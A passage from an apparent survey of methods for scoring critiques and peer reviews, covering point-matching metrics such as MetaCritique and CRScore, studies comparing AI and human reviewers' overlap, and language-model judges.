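F1 scores B far above C, unlike ROUGE and the topic count. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so A's perfect precision raises its score little. But F1 gives D's serious objection a 0 because the objection isn't in the reference. Precision gives full marks to D, but also to A.

The scores also depend on how finely the splitter divides the text. If it kept the reference's first sentence as one point, the reference would have three points and B would make one of them, so B's F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 though B is unchanged. Padding can also raise precision. If C's author added three true but useless statements, such as "The report covers 240 pupils", C's precision would rise from 0.33 to 0.67.

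The formulas also count every point equally. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models that review code, reports a version of F1 in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one, and a low-severity finding counts half as much as a medium one. Suppose a longer reference listed the missing control group as critical and A's four remarks as low-severity. Without weights, a critique that raised only the control group would have a recall of 1/5, and A would have 4/5. With weights, their recalls would be 4/6 and 2/6. The weighting corrects the order, but someone still has to decide how severe each fault is, and the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about that.

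### MetaCritique

In January 2024, Sun and colleagues automated the whole procedure with GPT-4 and called it MetaCritique. The work under criticism is a model's answer to a question, and GPT-4 does the following:

1. It writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the model's answer, to serve as references.
2. It splits the reference critique and the critique being scored into points.
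3. It decides whether each of the critique's points is factual, using the reference answer as a guide, and whether the critique states or implies each of the reference's points. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of questions and flawed answers from 16 public datasets, covering question answering, reasoning, summarisation and judging whether one statement follows from another. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models, making 300 in total. For the human scores, two postgraduate students did the third step by hand, and another student reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. The formulas then turned these labels into a human-derived F1 for each critique.

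| Score | Pearson's r with human-derived F1, human-written critiques | Same, model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 rating from 1 to 7 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MetaCritique precision | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| MetaCritique recall | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| MetaCritique F1, with open models instead of GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

For the human-written critiques, recall alone did as well as F1. Sun and colleagues suggest that people made fewer factual mistakes, so their precision scores varied little.

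### Human scores that share the metric's method

These correlations are much higher than those for overlap metrics or topic counts, but they measure something different, because the students never rated a critique as a whole. They worked from GPT-4's points and references, and their labels went into the same formulas as GPT-4's. The human and automated scores could therefore differ only where a student and GPT-4 labelled a point differently.

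GPT-4's labels matched the students' on 85% to 89% of points, about as often as those of another student who labelled a sample of 100. That accuracy is almost enough to produce the correlations by itself. If each critique had 8 points, the human-derived precision had a standard deviation of 0.25 across critiques, and GPT-4 got a random 12% of the labels wrong, the two sets of precision scores would correlate at 0.86. The same would be true if the students and GPT-4 had labelled something unrelated to quality, such as whether each point contained a number.

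The 0.84 and 0.89 therefore show that GPT-4 could take over the students' labelling, but not that F1 follows a reader's judgement of the whole critique. The comparison with the single GPT-4 rating is unfair for the same reason. If a rater gave most of the credit for finding the one serious fault, their ratings would correlate poorly with a score that counts all points equally, even if experts agreed with the rater.

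The shared references also hide errors, because if GPT-4's reference critique missed a fault, neither GPT-4 nor the students would give recall credit to a critique that found it. Two students rated GPT-4's material before the main test and gave its reference critiques an average of 6.56 out of 7. This suggests the references were generally good, but they could still have missed faults.

Sun and colleagues' ranking of critics shows why an independent rating would matter. Human-written critiques had the highest precision, 83%, but their average F1 was 64%, lower than GPT-3.5's 69% and the 71% of AUTO-J, a small open model built for evaluation. The human-written critiques averaged 3.3 points, while GPT-4's references averaged 7.0, so people lost recall by being brief. Some readers may well prefer a few well-chosen points to a longer list.

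In one experiment, GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once using each of the two model-written critiques, and human evaluators picked the better revision. GPT-4 also judged the revisions separately. The critique with the higher F1 tended to lead to the better revision, and choosing critiques by precision or recall alone worked less well. This is better and more independent evidence that F1 measures something useful, because the human evaluators compared revised answers instead of labelling points. But GPT-4 wrote both the reference critiques and the revisions, so it may have revised better with critiques that resembled its own.

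A direct test would be to have people who had not seen the list of points rate each critique as a whole, and then correlate their ratings with F1. Sun and colleagues themselves warn against using recall for creative tasks, where good suggestions vary too much for a reference to include them all.

### CRScore

Naik and colleagues published CRScore, a metric for code reviews, in September 2024. It replaces the reference critique with a list of points a review of a code change might address. A small language model, trained on GPT-4's output for 1,000 code changes, writes statements about what the change does and what it implies. Code-analysis tools add problems they detect, such as unused variables and overlong functions.

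A program then turns every list item and every sentence of the review into an embedding, leaving out very common words. A sentence and an item match if their cosine similarity is above 0.7314. Naik and colleagues got this threshold from GPT-3.5's reviews of 9,869 code changes, by averaging the similarity between each sentence and its closest list item. CRScore consists of three scores:

conciseness = review sentences that match at least one list item / all review sentences

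comprehensiveness = list items that match at least one review sentence / all list items

relevance = 2 × conciseness × comprehensiveness/(conciseness + comprehensiveness)

These measures have the same form as precision, recall and F1, but conciseness differs from point precision because it measures whether a sentence is on topic, and a false sentence can be on topic.

Two raters scored about 2,600 reviews by nine systems from 1 to 5. These are the Spearman correlations with their ratings of relevance:

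| Metric | Single reviews | Nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.0001 | −0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| chrF++ | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Magicoder as a judge | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| CRScore relevance | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Magicoder is the small model that Naik and colleagues trained to write the lists. When they asked the original version to score reviews directly, it did half as well as CRScore on single reviews. Making a list first therefore seems to help a weak model a lot, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. The list also saves computation because the program can reuse it for every review of the same code change.

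Two crude baselines inflate the 0.95 correlation over nine systems. Naik and colleagues expected them to come last, and both the raters and CRScore ranked them last. Over the other seven systems, the correlation is 0.89. The only real disagreement was over Llama 3 8B, which the raters ranked second and CRScore ranked fourth.

Matching sentences to items is much less accurate. The raters noted which list items each review addressed, and only 52% of the program's matches were among them. The program also missed 31% of the raters' matches. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, since a higher one removes false matches but loses more true ones. However, the threshold has little effect on the final scores' correlation with the ratings, which stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 for all thresholds tested from 0.6 to 0.8.

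### The raters' list

CRScore's human ratings are more independent than MetaCritique's, because raters gave each review a score from 1 to 5 instead of labelling points for a formula. But they worked from CRScore's own list of statements, with the wrong and unverifiable ones removed and the ones they thought were missing added.

The rating instructions also resemble the metric's formulas. A review earned a 5 for conciseness if practically all of it related to the list, and a 5 for comprehensiveness if it covered practically every item. The relevance rating, like a harmonic mean, had to lie between the other two, and closer to the lower one if that was very low.

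Naik and colleagues offer three arguments that this did not bias the ratings towards CRScore. The first is that the raters had edited the list, but the edited and original versions still shared most of their content. Depending on the programming language, the raters judged 79% to 85% of the model's statements correct, and the statements they added amounted to only 3% to 9% of the original number.

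The second argument is that the GPT-4o judge, which never saw the list, agreed with the raters better than CRScore did. This shows that a scorer could do well without the list, but the list may still have helped CRScore. Without it, CRScore's correlation might have been 0.45 instead of 0.54, and GPT-4o's lead would have been larger. GPT-4o also shared the raters' definitions, since its instructions defined a relevant review as one that is both concise and comprehensive.

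The third argument is that nobody can judge how much a review covers without a list of what it should cover. That is a good reason to give raters a list, but they could have written one from the code before seeing the metric's list. The 0.54 probably somewhat overestimates how well CRScore would match programmers who rated reviews in their own way. It is hard to say by how much without collecting such ratings.

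### CRScore's worst errors

Naik and colleagues looked at reviews on which CRScore and the raters disagreed most. CRScore's relevance score was in the top fifth of its range for 98 reviews that the raters gave a 1, and in the bottom fifth for 16 reviews that they gave a 5. Leaving out these reviews, about 4% of the total, raises the correlation from 0.54 to 0.64.

One of the underrated reviews concerns a change that adds a column called "has_all_data" to a database table. The reviewer objects that no other code uses the column, so it wastes space. The raters gave the review a 5 and CRScore gave it 0. The statements on the list are that the change adds a column, that someone may want to track whether the data are complete, and that existing rows will have no value in it. These all describe the change or its effects, and none resembles the objection that the column is useless. Lists in such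 cases were also short, averaging 2.4 items compared with 4.8 overall.

CRScore also has trouble with very short reviews. The raters gave "Why do we need these imports?" a 5, but it too scored 0. Once the program drops the common words, it has little left to compare.

Code snippets appeared in 45% of the overrated reviews, compared with 28% of all reviews. In one overrated review, the reviewer asks whether a line should use "module_name.encode('ascii')", but the new version of the line already does. CRScore gave this review the maximum score, and the raters gave it the minimum. The same kind of mistake lets Critique C score well on ROUGE.

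In 2025, Naik and colleagues followed CRScore with CRScore++, which combines a language model's feedback with checks by code-analysis tools to train models that write reviews.

### Recall, precision and mapping density in PRAIB

Newer studies apply point matching to whole peer reviews. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared reviews by five models with human reviews of the same machine-learning papers. For papers from 2025, one small language model extracted the strengths and weaknesses from each review as separate points. A second model decided whether a generated point and a human point shared at least one substantive piece of information. The study then computed:

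- recall, the share of human points that at least one generated point covers
- precision, the share of generated points that match at least one human point
- mapping density, the average number of generated points that match each human point

The results for weaknesses were:

| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Recall | Precision | Mapping density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.2 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 2.35 |
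| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.9 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.73 |
| OpenReviewer 8B | 6.3 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

PRAIB's precision differs from point precision because it depends on whether a human reviewer made the same point, not on whether the point is sound. Critique D would get 0 on PRAIB's precision. A false complaint would get full credit if a human reviewer had made the same mistake.

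Recall depends heavily on how many weaknesses a model lists per review. The correlation between the two is 0.93 across the five models, although five models are too few to measure it precisely. GPT-5 listed nearly twice as many weaknesses as human reviewers, who averaged 5.6, so it had more chances to match each of theirs.

GPT-5's mapping density was 2.35, meaning that on average 2.35 of its points matched each human weakness. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 breaks human observations into finer ones and is needlessly wordy, but a lenient matcher could produce the same figure. Two points can share substantive information and still make different criticisms, as B and C do when they both say that marks often rise over a term. Żurawicki and colleagues checked by hand how well a model detected mathematical content, but they report no such check of the matcher, so the recall of 0.93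 may be too high. They used another model to score the reviews' comments for qualities such as helpfulness and verifiability but report no human ratings of quality, so PRAIB can't show whether people would judge reviews with higher recall to be better.

### Point matching as a training reward

Two projects from 2026 train models with similar scores but differ in what they count as an error. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model counts the points that a generated critique shares with human ones. Precision is this count divided by the number of generated points, so a sound point that is missing from the human critiques lowers it. *CriticGen* (2026) reports a similar precision score in its evaluation, computed from a table of similarities between units of the generated text and units of the reference.

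*EnGRICH* has a more refined scheme. One model, trained on human critiques, lists the key points that a good critique of two competing answers should cover. Another labels each key point as a match, as missing or as incorrect, which means that the critique gets it wrong. If m, u and e are the numbers of matching, missing and incorrect key points,

Keypoint-F1 = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

Getting a key point wrong therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out. If the key points came from the tutoring reference, B would match two and miss two, scoring 4/6, or 0.67. If B also included the claim that the school had forced pupils to use the app, it would get one of the missing points wrong, and its score would fall to 4/7, or 0.57.

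But this formula doesn't count errors that don't concern a key point. If B instead claimed that only 40 pupils had signed up, its Keypoint-F1 would stay at 0.67. MetaCritique would count the false claim, which would lower B's precision to 3/4 and its F1 to 0.6. Training a model on Keypoint-F1 alone would not penalize such mistakes.

*EnGRICH* also rewards the model for choosing the answer that people preferred, and gives credit for the critique only if the choice is right. On all seven benchmarks, models trained this way chose better than those trained with the competing methods. This is evidence that the reward helps, but the benchmarks test the final choice, not how people would rate the critiques.

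### Checks against human labels

Code review researchers have checked more of the individual steps against human judgement. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) used a language model to judge whether a generated comment identified the same issue as the original reviewer. The model's verdicts agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.53, which the paper calls substantial, though that value is usually labelled moderate. People who could see the code also judged separately whether each comment raised a valuable issue. This is sensible because a comment can be valuable without matching the reference.

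*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) compares a model's labels for review comments with those of three human annotators. A statistical test counts how many of the annotators the model could justifiably replace, with an adjustable allowance for the model being cheaper. The model could replace none of them with an allowance of 0.2 or less, two at 0.3 and all three at 0.5. The software engineers who did the labelling found it complex and slow, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from the model.

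Better reference lists would improve matching by any model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built lists of defects for 2,269 code-review tasks from the reviewers' comments and the programmers' later changes. They ran the extraction three times, kept only the tasks whose lists were consistent across runs, and then had experienced developers check the results. Each entry records the defect's severity and whether the programmer has fixed it yet, so a critique gets no credit for including a defect that is already fixed.

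*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) needs no matching model because it turns each human reviewer's concern into a test that a computer can run. A coding agent revises the program using an AI tool's review comments, and the tool gets credit if the revised program passes the test. Four tools each passed between 20% and 32% of the 234 tests, and together they passed 41.5%. Human reviewers scored 100% only because the tests came from their own comments.

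The researchers rated the tools' comments by hand and found them useful. They concluded that the tools scored low because their comments raised different concerns from those of the human reviewers, not because the tools' reviews were poor. The hand-rated sample covered only six code changes, too few to show how common this is.

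## Whether agreement with human critics is a sign of quality

Using point recall against a list of human critics' points to measure quality assumes that sound critics of the same work find mostly the same faults. A critique that misses the listed points is probably poor if that assumption holds, but otherwise it may just make different, equally valid points. Critique D, for example, makes a sound objection that isn't in the reference critique.

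### The hit rate

One way to test the assumption is to score human critics against each other. Liang, Zhang and colleagues did this for research papers in their 2023 study, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* Their measure, the hit rate, is the share of one review's comments that another review also makes. Teo and colleagues describe the system that wrote the study's AI reviews. It split each paper into its parts, truncated long texts to fit the model's input limit, and prompted GPT-4 for structured feedback. A language model then compared this feedback with the human reviews.

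*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers was 30.85% on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 39.23% on 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both figures were very close to the overlap between two human reviewers.

An overlap of 31% is about what a second human reviewer would have got, so it is a better score than it looks next to 100%. The overlap doesn't show whether GPT-4's unmatched comments were mistakes or good points that the human reviewers had overlooked. To find out, experts have to judge the comments directly.

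### Expert ratings of 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues collected such judgements for a study published in May 2026. They used 82 papers from Nature-family journals in the physical, biological and health sciences, and the first-round human reviews of each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the pre-review manuscripts, making at most five criticisms per paper. The 45 scientists then rated 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. A criticism that got the top rating on all three counted as "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

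| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more significant on average. Some of that advantage probably comes from the instructions, which told the models to raise only significant issues. Human reviewers had no such limit, and many also list small corrections.

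Kim and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to find which points different reviewers shared. On average, a human reviewer recovered 25.8% of another's points, and an AI reviewer recovered 27.1%. Mistakes can't explain most of the disagreement between people, since even the worst human reviews were 79% correct. Two competent reviewers of the same paper mostly make different points that are both sound, so the assumption behind recall is false for these papers.

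The overlap between reviews gives a rough estimate of how much a single review may leave out, just as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animal twice. Human reviews averaged 8.8 points. If reviewers worked independently and all faults were equally easy to find, an overlap of 25.8% would imply about 34 possible points per paper, and three reviewers together would find about 59% of them. Some faults are easier to spot than others, which raises the overlap, so the true number is probably higher than 34.

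### AI points that no human raised

Of the AI reviewers' points, 74.0% matched a point by at least one human reviewer. This is compatible with the 27.1% above, which is the share of human reviewers' points that the AI reviews matched. AI reviews averaged only 4.2 points, so most of those could match something in three human reviews and still leave most of the human points unmatched.

| Experts' rating of AI points | Matched | Unmatched |
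|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Highly significant, among correct points | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| Enough evidence, among correct points of some significance | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Fully positive | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The differences in correctness and evidence are small enough to be chance, but those in the other two rows are not. A critique with a low recall score is therefore not necessarily poor, because its unmatched points may be almost as good as matched ones. Matched points are slightly more likely to be important. Among correct AI points, the correlation between being matched (1 or 0) and being highly significant (1 or 0) is only about 0.05. It might be higher for less selective critics, whose points would vary more in importance.

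Recall gives no credit for a generated point that no human reviewer made, whether the point is irrelevant or the human reviewers missed it. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert called this irrelevant because the research centre CERN keeps such material internal and authors aren't expected to share it. Human reviewers in the field would know not to ask. In another case, GPT-5.2 read a paper's source code and found that the main text and the algorithm described the central method inconsistently. No other reviewer had checked this, and the expert admitted to rarely doing so because it takes too long.

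### Same target, same criticism

Coverage also depends on what counts as a match. Kim and colleagues distinguish a point's target, the part of the paper it is about, from the criticism it makes of that part. If one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to tell apart, their points have the same target but make different criticisms. Critiques B and C also criticise the same target, the control group, in different ways.

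| Share of a human reviewer's points covered by | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer covers far more of a human review than another person does by the looser standard, but about the same amount by the stricter one. AI reviewers therefore tend to examine the same parts of a paper as people but find different things wrong with them. A lenient matcher would make this look like an advantage for AI, as PRAIB's may have done for GPT-5.

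AI reviewers also agree with each other much more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired points from different reviews and found that 20.9% of pairs from two different AI models made the same criticism, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two different people. Scoring critiques against a reference written by a language model, as MetaCritique does, could therefore give other language models higher scores because they tend to make the same criticisms.

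### Correcting for an imperfect matcher

An automatic matcher misses some true matches and reports some false ones. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on 164 pairs of points that they had labelled by hand. It found 61 of the 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and rejected 91 of the 94 other pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, uses these two rates to estimate the true share of matches from the share the matcher reports:

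true share = (reported share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs really match. The matcher finds 87.1% of them, or about 44, and wrongly matches 3.2% of the other 950, or about 30. It therefore reports 74 matches, or 7.4%, which is nearly 50% more than the true number. The correction gives (0.074 + 0.968 − 1)/(0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.042/0.839 = 0.05, the true share.

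In the real data, the correction lowered the share of matching pairs from 7.5% to 5.1% between people and AI, and from 6.0% to 3.4% between different people. The share between AI models hardly changed from around 20%, because at that level missed and false matches cancel out.

The corrected share of matches between human reviewers, 3.4%, is uncertain, with a published 95% interval of 0 to 7.7%. If the correction is right, about half of the reported matches between human reviewers were false. The correction depends on the matcher's specificity, which was estimated from three errors in 94 pairs. With one error, the corrected share would be 5.7%, and with five it would be 0.8%. None of the 164 test pairs came from two human reviewers, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the matcher does equally well on such pairs.

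The correction adjusts a total but can't identify which matches are false, so false matches still affect the comparison of matched and unmatched AI points. Each AI point was compared with about 25 human points. If each comparison had an independent 3.2% chance of producing a false match, an AI point that no human had raised would have a 56% chance of at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because most pairs in the full data are about plainly different parts of a paper and should be easier to reject than the test pairs. But any false matches make the two groups look more alike, so matching may be more strongly related to importance than the correlation of 0.05 suggests.

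### Coverage at equal length

Fichtl and colleagues measured how much recall rises with longer reviews, using 50 ICLR submissions and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, including strengths, compared with 11 for human reviews. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. A human reviewer, scored the same way against the paper's other reviewers, covered 27%.

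For a fairer comparison, Fichtl and colleagues calculated length-normalised coverage. For each paper, they took K, the average number of weaknesses per human review, and averaged the coverage of all possible sets of K weaknesses from the review being scored. Suppose a generated review lists 20 weaknesses and K is 5. If exactly one of the 20 matches a human point, a random set of five includes it a quarter of the time, so that point adds 0.25 to the number covered instead of 1. If two match, the point adds 0.45.

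After this adjustment, GPT-5 was about level with the human reviewers, and the two other models tested were close. Most of GPT-5's lead had therefore come from the number of points it made. Random sets are a harsh test for a critic that can identify its most important points, because they give no credit for ranking. Under Kim and colleagues' five-point limit, a critic can choose which points to include, and AI and human coverage were still almost equal.

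Scores also vary with the kind of paper. GPT-5's coverage was 52% on ICLR papers and 33% on *Nature Communications* papers, while human reviewers' coverage was 27% and 14%. A recall of 0.3 would be slightly above the human baseline at ICLR but about twice the baseline at *Nature Communications*, so a recall score means little without a human baseline from the same set of papers.

### Student projects with verified faults

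Low overlap would be less of a problem if it came only from careless human reviews. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) used a more carefully checked reference. About five students reviewed each of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The instructor then evaluated their reviews, added comments and published a combined list of faults. Four AI reviewers, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, could read and run each project's code and make up to 15 points.

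On average, the four AI reviewers found between 32% and 36% of the listed faults. They also raised many that weren't listed, and Lee and colleagues confirmed several of these by hand. In one epidemic model, the number of people losing immunity should have depended on the number who had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four AI reviewers noticed this error, which no human reviewer caught. The instructor's checks made it likely that the listed faults were real, but couldn't ensure that the list included every fault.

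The human reviewers also made 271 points that none of the four AI reviewers made, and more than half of these concerned the project's argument or the interpretation of its results. For example, human reviewers recognised when the data couldn't determine one of a model's parameters, whereas the AI reviewers looked for a fault in the calculation. Low recall does reflect a weakness here, but this became clear only because someone read the missed points and sorted them by type.

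The AI reviewers also differed greatly in ways that their recall didn't reflect. One, which had a checklist and course notes, criticized about 13 of the 16 projects from 2021 for not comparing the students' model with a simpler one. The version without these materials never raised this as a separate major point, but it found more errors in the code. Their average recall was 36% and 32% respectively, and the differences in recall among the four reviewers were not statistically significant.

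Lee and colleagues judged 75% of the automatic matches clearly right, 7.4% wrong, and the rest debatable. Missed matches are harder to count. In one project, for example, a human reviewer suspected that part of the model was "a misfit", and the AI reviewers found the line of code that was probably to blame. The matcher treated the symptom and its cause as separate points.

### Better reference lists

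These results are evidence against using one reviewer's comments as the standard. They are weaker evidence against using a list of points that experts have validated or that several reviewers raised independently.

Suppose a paper has 2 serious faults and 20 minor ones, and each reviewer notices a serious fault half the time and a minor one a tenth of the time. On average, one reviewer's list will contain 1 serious fault and 2 minor ones, while a list of the points that at least two of three reviewers raised will contain 1 serious fault and only 0.56 minor ones. A generated critique that misses a point on the second list is therefore more likely to have missed a serious fault. This advantage shrinks if reviewers share habits, such as always asking for more experiments, because they will then agree on points they raise out of habit.

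The data give this argument some support. One AI reviewer recovered 36.3% of the human points that Kim and colleagues' experts rated fully positive, compared with 26.9% of all human points. If about 40% of the human points were fully positive, as in the best and worst reviews combined, the AI recovered about 21% of the rest. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 covered 46% of the human points labelled essential, 34% of those labelled recommended and 12% of those labelled minor. A language model assigned those labels from the text of the reviews, so they show how serious a point sounded, not whether it was right.

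### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues turned their validated points into a benchmark, PeerReview Bench. It covers 78 of the 82 papers, because the other four had no fully positive human points. Each paper's list combines the fully positive points from up to three human reviews and has 10 points on average. A point raised by two reviewers appears twice and so counts double. The benchmark scores an AI review on recall against this list and on precision, which is the share of the review's own points that an automatic rater judges fully positive.

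A second scientist rated the points for only 27 of the original 82 papers, so most of the lists depend on one person's judgement. This is a weakness because the scientists often disagreed about significance.

Three of the models on the benchmark were also in the original study, so the benchmark's scores can be compared with the experts' views.

| AI reviewer | Experts: at least as good as the best human review | Experts: fully positive points | Benchmark precision | Benchmark recall |
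|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30–32% | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 30–32% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% |

The experts clearly preferred GPT-5.2's reviews, and GPT-5.2 also has the highest precision of the three systems. But it has the lowest recall, even against a validated list. This direct comparison is evidence against using recall to predict experts' opinions of whole reviews, though three systems are far too few for a reliable correlation.

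The automatic rater's precision scores are 29 percentage points above the experts' figure for GPT-5.2 and 22 above for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 3 above for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The rater evidently applies a looser standard than the experts did, and the size of the gap depends on the model. This may be partly because its instructions define any criticism that would genuinely help the paper as significant.

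The limit on the number of points in a review also affects its scores. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 15, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its precision from 93.8% to 95.5%. The model had evidently left good points out of the shorter reviews.

### How closely the automatic raters match experts

Kim and colleagues tested three models as automatic raters on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated.

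| Agreement with the first scientist | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

Agreement on correctness is weak evidence of a model's quality, even though the models seem nearly as good as a second expert. Both scientists called 743 of the 908 criticisms correct, and they disagreed about 129. If those disagreements split evenly, a rater that approved every criticism would agree with the first scientist about 89% of the time, more often than any of the three models did.

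Spotting false criticisms is a harder test for a rater. Both scientists rejected 36 of the 908 criticisms, and GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of those 36. It also rejected 41 of the 743 that both scientists accepted, often because the paper answered part of the objection. In one of the 13, an AI reviewer had said that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because of a real statistical problem, but the paper had already dealt with that problem. The benchmark may therefore overstate the precision of critics whose mistakes sound technical.

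### Measures that don't depend on likeness to people

Another approach is to describe what a critique does instead of counting the points it shares with others. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR submissions with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model. A language model labelled each point by its function. Of the weaknesses people raised, 45% concerned a paper's concepts, significance or limitations, compared with 38% of those Gemma raised. Gemma more often gave explicit reasons for its criticisms. In their questions, Gemma more often asked authors to connect different parts of their work, while people more often pointed towards a specific revision.

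Some of these differences favour Gemma, so moving closer to the human profile would not always be an improvement. Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that stressed the concerns of expert reviewers. Gemma's average score for how fully it argued a criticism rose from 1.77 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, far above the human average of 1.58. The share of its questions that guided revision fell from 36% to 31%, further below the human 44%. Both changes moved Gemma away from the human profile, so a single similarity score would not have shown that authors got more reasoning but less guidance.

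These labels, like a topic count, don't show whether a point is true, so Yang and colleagues' study can show how human and generated reviews differ, but not which are better.

Teo and colleagues avoid human reviews by putting known faults into papers. Their program maps a paper's claims and evidence, picks a statement and replaces it with one that contradicts the rest of the paper. They made 1,164 contradictions from 257 papers. They considered a contradiction less serious the further the statement was from the paper's main claims on the map, and AI reviewers did find fewer of the distant ones. A language model decides whether a review has identified the planted fault. It correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time on unaltered papers, and in another check it recognised 86.8% of the genuine detections.

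Because the fault is certain to exist, a review that misses it has missed a real problem, whereas a fault on a human reference list may not be real. But contradictions are only one kind of fault, and the tutoring report has a serious fault without containing a contradiction. Planted faults can also be easier to notice than natural ones. People who checked 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

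## Language models as judges of critiques

A language-model judge rates a critique directly, so it doesn't need a list of other critics' points. It can credit Critique D, whose objection isn't in the reference critique, and it can mark down Critique C after checking the tutoring report and finding no control group. But both the judge and the people whose ratings researchers use to test it may also reward length and polish.

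### Ways to set up a judge

In the simplest set-up, the judge receives the work and one critique and gives a single score. In a pairwise set-up, it receives two critiques and picks the better one. Pairwise choices avoid the problem of some judges scoring more strictly or leniently than others, but they require more judgements, since comparing every pair among 20 critiques takes 190 comparisons instead of 20 scores.

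Judges also tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *CRITICEVAL* when they tested how well models choose between two answers. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model picked the better answer both times. A model that always picked the first answer would be right about half the time if each pair were shown only once, but would score zero in this test.

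With a rubric, a judge gives several marks instead of one. The judges in *ProReviewer* (2026) mark peer reviews from 1 to 5 on actionability (whether authors can tell what to improve), grounding (whether they can tell where the problem is), technical depth and verifiability. Three different models mark each review, and the final score is the average of their marks. None of the three is the base model of a reviewing system in the comparison, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own writing.

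Any of these set-ups can include a reference critique. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) uses a reference review that combines the human reviews, along with a rubric written for each paper. For the tutoring report, one rubric item might be whether the critique mentions the lack of a comparison group. This would help a weak judge rank B above A, but it could also lead the judge to score D too low.

*CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of how much a reference answer helps GPT-4 judge text. The test used 3,200 answers by eight models to general questions, rather than critiques. GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 with a reference answer and 0.52 without one. When the scores were averaged for each model, both correlations were above 0.99, so the reference made a difference only for single answers.

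### CriticEval

In 2024, Lan and colleagues tested judges on critiques of model answers from nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, mathematics and coding. Four models wrote the critiques, and three human experts rated their quality. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference critiques, which human annotators then reviewed and corrected.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with human ratings, with reference | Same, without reference |
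|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Human raters averaged 0.79. GPT-4 Turbo came fairly close to this with a reference but was far below it without one. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from the reference, perhaps because it was too weak to use the comparison.

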